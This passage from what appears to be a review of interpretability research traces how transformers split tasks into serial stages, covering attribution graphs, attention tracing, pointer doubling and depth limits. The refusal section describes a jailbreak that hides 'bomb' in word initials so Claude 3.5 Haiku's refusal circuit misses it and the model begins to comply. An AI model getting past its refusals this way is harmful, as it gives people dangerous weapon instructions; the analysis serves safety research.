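Training pushes this sum towards the real MLP output and penalises the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose logits it raises.

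When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with such a substitute, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the substitute's. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation, so tracing stops wherever it reaches one.

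Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a target $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the effect is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the target's input is the sum of the effects that reach it. Each effect is an arrow in the graph. An arrow between features at different token positions runs through attention heads, possibly through several in sequence.

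Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand into supernodes, which are the boxes shown in the simplified diagrams of the published case studies. For example, several features that respond to Texas in different contexts become one box labelled "Texas".

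### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two internal steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data.

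In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features that promote the output "Austin". In a parallel branch, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin". The longest path in either branch passes through three supernodes. The graph also has several shortcuts. "Texas" and "say a capital" features each raise the logit of "Austin" directly, and "Dallas" features have positive links to "Austin" features that bypass "Texas".

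Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer came only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features would not have changed it.

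The swap doesn't measure how much the two hops and the shortcut each contribute to the normal answer. Some swaps needed a stronger injection, particularly when the new features represented a place that isn't a US state.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the Dallas case on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers. Their software groups features into supernodes by how they respond to a few related prompts. It put 458 features into eight supernodes, while a published hand-made version has 21 features in five. About 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output flowed through the automatic supernodes and 30% through the hand-made ones, so most of the influence on this answer lies outside the hand-made diagram.

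Both groupings still worked well in swaps. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer to "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states, without freezing attention. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the hand-made ones for 38, while random features from the same layers never succeeded. However, they tried every combination of city, state and capital features and counted a success if any combination worked. Some successes may come from injecting the answer itself, so these results are stronger evidence for the labels than for the chain from city to state to capital.

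### Adding two numbers without carrying

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the serial method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one, and then add the tens. But its attribution graph shows a different method.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 activate "add something ending in 9", which activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Another path estimates the size of the answer. In it, "add something near 57" feeds "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds "the sum is near 92". A third path has intermediate precision. The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output. The model doesn't need to carry because the estimate already gives roughly the right tens.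 The longest path has five supernodes.

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this result, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning.

They also explain why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions, here one from each number, so if $f(x, y)$ is its input for $x + y$, then

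$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature that recognises a sum of 5 must be active for both terms on the left. At least one term on the right must then also exceed the threshold, so the feature wrongly responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well. A sum feature therefore has to get its input from earlier features that respond to specific pairs, like entries in an addition table, so it needs at least two MLP stages after the numbers arrive at the equals sign. The answer may not need both stages, because the table-like features also raise the logits of suitable answers directly.

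The path gets longer when addition is only part of the problem. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 raise the logit of 9, but they also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. The same table-like features appear when the model predicts the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year the journal began. In that case the model must first work out that it should add and which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how it does this.

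### Choosing a rhyme at the line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and wait until the last word to find one that both rhymed and made sense.

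In the graph for the last word, features at "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which activate features for the candidate words. These activate "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, just before the model outputs "rabbit". The longest path has four supernodes and moves between tokens at least twice, from "it" to the line break and from there to the end of the second line.

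Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit". Steering these features had an effect only at the line break. When the researchers injected a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

The planned word also influences the words leading up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features feed features for comparisons, which raise the logit of "like". The plan can affect the last word directly through attention and indirectly through the text it helped produce. The indirect route passes through written tokens, so it can have more serial stages than the number of layers allows. The count of four supernodes covers only the direct route.

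Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned.

### A diagnosis and a refusal

A problem that takes longer to explain doesn't always have a longer path. In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and the model has to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It answers "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" isn't in the prompt.

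The path has three supernodes: the patient's condition, preeclampsia, and other symptoms of preeclampsia. Most of the complexity comes from features that act in parallel. Five groups of features describe the patient, of which pregnancy contributes most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders are active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits these disorders.

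The circuit for refusing to explain how to make a bomb has four supernodes. Features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb", which activates "requests about dangerous weapons". That supernode activates more general features for harmful requests and refusals, which raise the logit of "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a prompt that gets past this circuit by hiding the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The model worked out the letters in parallel, and each letter separately raised the logit of the output. No feature for the whole word formed before the model wrote it, so the refusal circuit had nothing to act on. Even after writing the word, the model started to comply and refused only in the next sentence. Activating a "make a bomb" feature as soon as the word appeared could trigger an immediate refusal. This suggests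 that the model had not connected the decoded word to the instruction to make it.

### Shapes that recur across graphs

Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" in their graphs. One feature often affects another both directly and through intermediate features, as in the Dallas case. Some links skip most of the model's layers. In arithmetic problems, for instance, first-layer features for the equals sign can directly promote simple numbers as the answer.

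The same feature is often active at many nearby tokens with similar links each time, which makes a graph wider but not longer. Similar features also recur in successive layers, so graphs made with ordinary transcoders contain many duplicates of the same concept. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that cross-layer transcoders reduce this duplication by sharing features across layers.

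In many graphs, the last token has features at all depths, while earlier tokens have them only in the lower layers. The model seems to move information to the last token early and do the remaining computation there, much as GPT-2 small does when it compares years. The circuits for indirect object identification and binding instead move information between tokens up to four times in sequence.

Late layers often contain features that lower the logit of the likely answer, such as one that suppresses "Austin". They resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

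### Steps that frozen attention hides

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the earlier token. This limitation matters most for induction. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a direct arrow from "Sally" to the output and omits the matching that makes induction work.

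Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's attention score splits into one term for each pair of a query-side and a key-side feature:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{remaining terms}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of feature $i$ at the query position, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the same for feature $j$ at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms involve constants and reconstruction errors. The feature pairs with the largest terms contribute most to the head's attention.

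Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which attention heads carry the influence that each arrow represents. The number of possible sequences of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They therefore used features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans only one layer and can't represent a chain of heads.

For "Aunt Sally", this revealed two attention stages. Heads at the first "Sally" attend to the title before it and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names of aunts and uncles, and to names in general, and fetch "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these later heads, the model suggested generic names for an aunt instead.

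Kamath and colleagues also tested a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the letter "B" in the prompt. With the new analysis, they found heads that attend to the option where "correct answer" features are active. Moving these features to another option could change the model's choice. It is still unclear how the model works out which option is correct, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

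Tracing attention can also show that a computation is shorter than expected. Kamath and colleagues found that when a model judges whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads respond if the stated colour fits "banana" and others if it doesn't. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the stated one. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 without first computing the answer.

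### Planning in smaller open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for similar planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using an ordinary transcoder at each layer. They set two conditions: forward planning, in which an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later, and backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word or concept.

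The simplest test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" feed into features that promote that word, which in turn feed into features that promote "an".

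Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether these steps happen in series. In cases where the models had failed to write "an", boosting the planning features to five times their normal activation made the correct article much more likely. When the researchers froze all other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. The effect therefore depends on the intermediate features, which is stronger evidence for a serial dependence than the graph's arrows alone.

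The results were different for rhyming couplets. The largest model completed about 60% of 985 first lines with a perfect rhyme. Near the end of the second line, the larger models attend back to the end of the first and retrieve the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen injected the features for another sound at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

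To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without the injection, then had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. The injection had changed the line's wording without making the new rhyme easier to reach. So the models mostly planned forward but not backward, except for a few features that seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

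This doesn't contradict the rabbit example, which comes from a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues also steered features for particular words, while Hanna and Ameisen steered features for sounds. The trend with size suggests that larger models can add a step between a planned word and the next token. But larger models in this family generally have both more layers and longer vectors, so the comparison can't show which of the two makes planning possible.

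### From supernodes to serial stages

We can estimate the minimum number of serial stages from the number of supernodes, although a supernode isn't itself a stage. A feature can affect only features that read at a later layer, so if the graph matches the model, a path through four features needs MLP computation in at least four layers. Each move to another token adds at least one attention stage. The rhyme has four supernodes and two moves, so it needs at least six stages. Addition has five supernodes and one move, from the numbers to the equals sign, so it also needs at least six. The Dallas example has three supernodes and one move, so it needs at least four.

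The true stage counts could be much higher. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to group features that promote one another, so a single supernode can contain a chain of features.

Cross-layer features shorten paths too. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders has a path of length seven that consists entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in layer 1. This is partly useful, because the chain mostly amplifies one signal. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal that nothing amplifies becomes relatively weaker. But in the same example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the city and country features keep reinforcing each other in later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction.

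For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from tokens to output has 2.3 arrows with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. The average path therefore passes through about one or two features in the first case and two or three in the second. These averages give more weight to stronger paths, so they describe the typical path of influence rather than the longest one.

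Pruning also favours short paths. The algorithm rescales the arrows into each node so that their absolute strengths add up to 1, and the strength of a path is the product of its arrows' strengths. If each step in a chain supplies 30% of the next step's input, a step one arrow from the output has an influence of 30% through that chain, compared with 9% at two arrows, 0.8% at four and 0.02% at seven. The default settings keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, so the early steps of a long chain are among the first to be removed unless they also affect the output by other routes.

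A weak chain can still determine the answer. If the other 70% of each step's input were the same for Dallas and Oakland, only the chain would make the model say "Austin" for one and "Sacramento" for the other. Lindsey and colleagues reduce the risk of losing such steps by marking important nodes by hand before the final pruning, which helps when the researcher already suspects that a node matters.

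The graphs also omit inactive features, so they miss steps that work by switching features off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues found this step by comparing the prompt with one about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin.

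The main reply to these concerns is that the researchers tested their graphs on the original model, though some of these tests are weak. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost guaranteed to affect the features it links to directly, because the same weights determine both the link and the intervention's direct effect. Effects further along the path, such as the changed answer when the researchers suppressed "Dallas", are more informative. On a sample of 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of switching off the first in the model.

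These tests are less reassuring for long paths. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the substitute and in the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the differences grew with each further layer. The researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of just switching them off, and they typically chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect.

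The published cases are also a selected group. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A long chain has more places where an error node or an attention pattern can interrupt the trace, so the successful cases probably overrepresent short paths. The researchers list as an open question how many consecutive steps a model can perform in one forward pass.

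### The tally for attribution graphs

The supernodes come from the descriptions of the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs. The stage counts are minimums inferred from the supernodes and the moves between tokens, assuming that the graph matches the model.

| Number | State capital | Addition | Rhyme | Diagnosis | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional steps | 2 (find the state, name its capital) | 3 (find the last digit, estimate the sum, combine them) | 3 (find the sound, choose a word, write it) | 2 (find the condition, name another symptom) | 2 (recognise the harmful request, refuse) |
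| Supernodes on the longest path | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attention stages | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| All stages | At least 4 | At least 6 | At least 6 | At least 4 | At least 5 |
| Width | 2 branches, plus shortcuts | 3 paths | At least 2 candidate words | 5 groups of findings and at least 2 candidate diagnoses | Unknown |
| Layer span | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
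| Share of behaviour explained | Unknown; swapping the state changes the answer to "Sacramento" | Unknown; suppressing "ends in 6" changes the answer to 98 | Unknown; an injected word ends the line in 70% of cases | Unknown; suppressing preeclampsia changes the suggested symptom | Unknown |

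## Theory and small trained models on how many stages a task needs

A traced circuit shows how many stages one model uses for a task, but a different model might manage with fewer. For example, the docstring model uses four attention stages, but 3-layer models with MLPs can do the same task. The number of stages a task requires is the smallest number with which any transformer of practical size could do it. The number a model uses is the length of the longest path in its circuit. In a standard transformer, the number the architecture allows is twice the number of layers. A model that does a task reliably must use at least the required number and at most the allowed number, but those two numbers can be far apart.

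### Why one forward pass is a shallow circuit

Computer scientists study serial computation with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, not parts of a language model. A Boolean circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using NOT gates and AND, OR and majority gates that can read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which allows the circuit to count. For longer inputs, the circuits can have more gates, up to a fixed power of the input's length, but the limit on depth stays the same.

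*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a forward pass as a circuit of this kind. Within a layer, the model does the same arithmetic at every token position at the same time, mostly multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Majority gates can add up any quantity of numbers at a fixed depth, so the depth of the equivalent circuit doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The formal result assumes that numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

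If a problem lies outside TC0, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of every length. The usual test case is to work out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five items, such as cups in a row. If each rearrangement amounts to an even number of swaps, there are 60 possible rearrangements, and they form a group called A5. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no TC0 circuit can solve this task for lists of every length.

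This limit concerns what happens as the list keeps growing, so it doesn't give a minimum number of stages for a list of ten instructions. A model with 30 layers might handle every list it is given in practice. For real models, it is more useful to know how fast the required depth grows with the number of steps.

### Eight links in three rounds

Some tasks that look serial need far fewer stages than steps. Suppose a text says that B manages A, C manages B, and so on up to I, and the question is who is eight levels above A. Following the links one at a time takes eight lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before.

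A method called pointer doubling takes three rounds. Each person starts with an entry that names their manager, except for person I, whose entry names I. In each round, everyone replaces their entry with the entry of the person it names.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | C | D | E | F |
| After round 1 | C | D | E | F | G |
| After round 2 | E | F | G | H | I |
| After round 3 | I | I | I | I | I |

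If $p_r(x)$ is the entry of person $x$ after $r$ rounds, then

$$p_{r+1}(x) = p_r(p_r(x)),$$

so each round doubles the distance and $k$ links take about $\log_2 k$ rounds. In a transformer, one attention stage can carry out a round. A head at each position attends to the position that the entry names and copies what it finds there. The price is extra parallel work. A's entry can jump from C to E in the second round only because C's entry changed in the first, even though the question wasn't about C.

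Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, who proved that one-layer models need to be very large for the induction task, also studied a longer version called *k*-hop induction, in which the model repeats the induction step $k$ times. In the sequence b c a b a, the first hop goes from the final a to the b that follows the earlier a. The second hop goes from that b to the c that follows the earlier b, so the two-hop answer is c. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), they prove that an efficient transformer needs a depth proportional to $\log k$ for this task, and that this depth is enough. They report that trained transformers follow the same threshold and end up similar to the construction in the proof.

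The same paper also gives a more general result, relating transformers to networks of computers that have small memories and exchange messages in rounds. A transformer with $R + 1$ layers can imitate $R$ rounds of such a network, and the network can imitate a transformer with $L$ layers in a number of rounds proportional to $L$. Any method that takes the network few rounds therefore gives a transformer with few layers. For instance, a transformer can find the connected parts of a graph with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the largest distance within a part. It probably can't use many fewer layers, assuming a well-known conjecture about how many rounds the computers need to tell one large ring from two rings of half the size.

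Doubling saves little on short chains. In *k*-hop induction, finding the links takes the two attention stages of an ordinary induction circuit. Eight hops take five attention stages in total with doubling and nine with one hop per stage. Four hops take four stages instead of five, and two hops take three either way. The traced circuits for binding and indirect object identification follow so few links that doubling would hardly shorten them, so their step-by-step structure is not evidence that language models cannot use doubling.

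### Combining instructions in pairs

A similar method works for the cups. Two rearrangements in a row equal one rearrangement, and the model can combine any neighbours first as long as it keeps their order. So it can combine the first instruction with the second while it combines the third with the fourth. Eight instructions become four, then two, then one, again in three rounds.

The same is true of any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one symbol at a time and updates its state after each one. Each symbol acts as a rule that assigns a next state to every current state, and two rules applied in a row combine into one rule of the same size. The sets of texts that such machines can recognise are called regular languages.

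Liu and colleagues applied this idea to transformers in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal point out that Liu and colleagues' construction needs different weights for each input length, has no residual connections and relies on unusual position encodings. It was therefore unclear whether a standard transformer could use it.

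Merrill and Sabharwal's own construction keeps the residual connections. In one version, a single set of weights works for every length, because the model repeats a block of layers more times on longer inputs. In a shallower version, the weights may change with length, and an input of $n$ symbols takes

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. That is 29 layers for 64 symbols and 77 layers for 262,144. These numbers show what is sufficient, and the true minimum may be much lower. An input of eight symbols takes 17 layers under the formula, which is more than one layer per symbol.

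They also give a construction for deciding whether a graph has a path from one point to another. After $\ell$ doublings, the model has computed, for every pair of points, whether a path of at most $2^\ell$ links connects them. To double the distance, it checks whether paths of the current length connect some midpoint to both points. Each doubling takes two layers, and a graph with 128 points takes 32 layers in all. Keeping the depth this small requires great width, because the model needs a blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and end, or about two million tokens for this graph.

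Width can't fully replace depth, however. A transformer with a fixed number of layers remains in TC0 if its width grows only polynomially with the input length. Some tasks also seem to need more than logarithmic depth. For example, if a widely believed conjecture is true, a transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length can't in general work out the output of a logic circuit, given the circuit and its inputs.

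### What trained models manage

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the A5 task, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 instructions. For each depth they took the best model and measured how many instructions it could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The depth $d$ needed for $n$ instructions was close to

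$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 .$$

Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical construction. The trained models needed fewer layers overall. By this fit, 64 instructions take about 13 layers, compared with 29 in the construction.

Extra width helped much less. In 6-layer models whose vectors had 128 to 1,024 numbers, each doubling of the width added about seven instructions. According to the first fit, a 24-layer model can follow roughly 310 instructions. If the trend in width continued, a 6-layer model would need vectors with more than 500 trillion numbers to match it.

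He and colleagues trained smaller models on the same task and measured how far into the list the models could track the combined rearrangement.

| Layers | Most stages the architecture allows | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 8 |
| 4 | 8 | about 30 |
| 8 | 16 | about 110 |

An 8-layer model can't apply 110 rearrangements one after another in 16 stages, so it must combine many of them in parallel. The two experiments disagree on the exact relation between depth and length. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's fit, an 8-layer model would handle only about 31 instructions, and each extra layer would multiply the length by the same factor. In He and colleagues' results, doubling the number of layers multiplies the length by a little less than four. The experiments used different setups and measures of success, so the details are still uncertain. In both, though, the number of steps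 grows faster than the number of layers.

Training can also miss a shortcut that exists. He and colleagues tried another group with 60 elements, A4 × Z5. A circuit of constant depth can solve the task for this group at any length, but at 128 instructions their models without written reasoning were right only 25% of the time. A model would get the same score by working out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the instructions and guessing the rest. On a group where order never matters, which works like adding numbers on a clock, the models solved the task completely.

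General language models do much worse in a single pass. He and colleagues described the A5 task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 60 named orientations of an object and the effect of each rotation. Without written reasoning, no model was right more than 3% of the time on lists of 4 to 16 rotations, compared with 1.7% for guessing. A 2-layer model trained on the task can follow about eight instructions, but it learned the effects of fixed symbols during training, while the Qwen3 models had to look up each rotation's effect in the prompt. Their failure may come from these lookups instead of a lack of depth.

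### One layer for indirect object identification

Small models trained on a single task can have very short circuits. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models without MLPs on a symbolic version of the IOI task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a second marker. At the second marker, the model predicts the name that appeared only once. For example, the answer after "John Mary Mary" is John.

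A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while one with two heads solved the task perfectly. The two heads run in parallel, so the circuit has one attention stage, compared with up to four in GPT-2 small.

This is possible because the names always occupy the same three positions. One head can add up the first two names while another subtracts the repeated one, leaving only the right answer. The trained heads roughly do this. The first head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second's mostly along the right name minus the wrong one, though the second also adds some of the sum. Without position information, the model was right only about 70% of the time.

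The simplified task leaves out most of what GPT-2 small has to handle. The task uses six names, each a single token, in only two arrangements. There are no other words, so the model doesn't have to find the names in a sentence or work out that a name should come next. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the experiment doesn't test new names or arrangements. GPT-2 small also has to use the same heads for many other kinds of text.

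Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than their tasks require because those models learn many tasks at once. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two models differ in both task and training. Varying the positions of the names wouldn't by itself require four attention stages. In principle, an attention head could average all the names and an MLP could then pick the one with the smaller share, which takes two stages.

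A model with two layers of one head each reached similar accuracy by using the heads in series, so the same task can have a circuit of one stage with two heads or two stages with one head each, depending on how many heads the model has in a layer. Removing the first head's output from the second head's query lowered accuracy by about 100%, from its value by about 93%, and from its key by about 27%. The 2025 version of the paper therefore describes the composition as working through queries and values, while the published version, Adhikari (2026), describes it as working mainly through queries and keys. Under either description, the circuit has two attention stages.

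### Five steps in three attention stages

A circuit for a harder task can also have few stages if some of the steps run in parallel. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained a small transformer to work out rules from examples and apply them in new combinations. For instance, the model might be shown that A means red, D means pink, and "A S D" means "pink red", so S swaps its two neighbours. It then has to translate a new combination of symbols. The model was 98% accurate on 2,000 test problems whose combinations of symbols and rules hadn't occurred in training.

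The model has two parts, an encoder that reads the problem and a decoder that writes the answer, each with two layers of eight heads. The researchers describe its algorithm in five steps:

1. Each symbol in the examples picks up its place in the question.
2. Each colour picks up that place from its symbol.
3. Each colour in the rule's output picks up the place of its symbol in the rule's input.
4. The decoder reads the next of the places from step 3.
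5. The decoder finds the colour with the matching place in the question and outputs it.

Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on steps 3 and 4, so the circuit has two branches that meet in step 5. The first branch goes through encoder heads 0.5 and 1.1. The second goes through encoder heads 1.0 and 1.2, which work in parallel, and then decoder head 0.6. Both end at decoder head 1.5, so each has three attention stages. As evidence for the first branch, Tang and colleagues found that switching off its first head together with a similar one removed the information about places from the next head's output. For a longer answer, the decoder repeats steps 4 and 5 for each new word, which adds forward passes but doesn't lengthen the circuit for any one word.

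*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) describes a model trained on a more serial task, tree search. The model uses backward chaining, working back from the goal towards the start. If each link takes an attention stage, a path of eight links needs eight stages, and the number of layers limits how far back the model can search in one pass. Once the model has the individual links, pointer doubling could cover the same path in three rounds. A model that follows links one at a time may therefore use more stages than its task requires.

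The IOI and compositional models can be set side by side by the same rule as the circuits in language models.

| Number | Symbolic IOI, one layer | Symbolic IOI, two layers | Compositional generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional steps | 2 (add up the names, subtract the repeated one) | 2 (gather information about the names, use it to pick one) | 5 |
| Attention stages | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All stages | 1 | 2 | At least 3 |
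| Width | 2 heads | 1 head per stage | 1 or 2 main heads per stage, plus others that do similar work |
| Layer span | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | All 4 across both branches |
| Accuracy of the whole model | 100% | Similar to the one-layer model | 98% |

### How much depth an architecture allows

Layer counts are a poor way to compare models whose layers do different things, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. They treat a network as a circuit whose gates do one small calculation each, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. The depth of a function $f$ is

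$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$ and $P$ is any path through it. The limit on size rules out a gigantic lookup table with an entry for every possible input.

Opaque serial depth applies this measure to the stretches of computation between points that people can read. For a chatbot that reasons in ordinary text, it is the depth of one forward pass.

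A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of nine operations in sequence. The first hidden layer takes two, because it multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function. The second takes four, because it multiplies, adds the four products in pairs over two rounds, and applies the function. The output takes three, because it multiplies and then adds in two rounds.

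Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real model is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on circuit depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, both by hand and with an automatic tool. The tool takes seconds instead of hours, but its limits are about 28% higher because it misses ways to shorten the circuit.

| Model | Upper limit by hand | Upper limit from the tool |
|---|---|---|
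| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These figures measure depth in elementary operations, not stages. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and allows at most 52 stages, so each stage accounts for an average of about 86 operations. Many of these operations add up long lists of numbers, so depth on this measure increases slightly with the length of the text. For the 1B model, doubling the length adds eight operations.

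Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a version called NLS depth that defines "readable" more specifically. Roughly, the tokens must come from a model first trained to imitate material that people can understand, and they must keep the kind of meaning they had in that training. Later training doesn't change the count, even if the model's written reasoning becomes garbled, so researchers can calculate the depth before training begins. However, a low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

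Their elementary operations are also more powerful, since a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values. They calculate a limit of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of the earlier figure for the same model. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

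The absolute depth depends heavily on what counts as one operation, so they recommend that developers with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

### Slow growth, and the comparison of Astra with GPT-4

Among models with public weights, depth has grown much more slowly than size. Sheffield and colleagues find that NLS depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model 16 times as large would be twice as deep. The Gemma 3 limits follow a similar pattern, with the 27B model about 2.6 times as deep as the 1B model.

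If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year and divide it between model size and data as in the past, this relation implies that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

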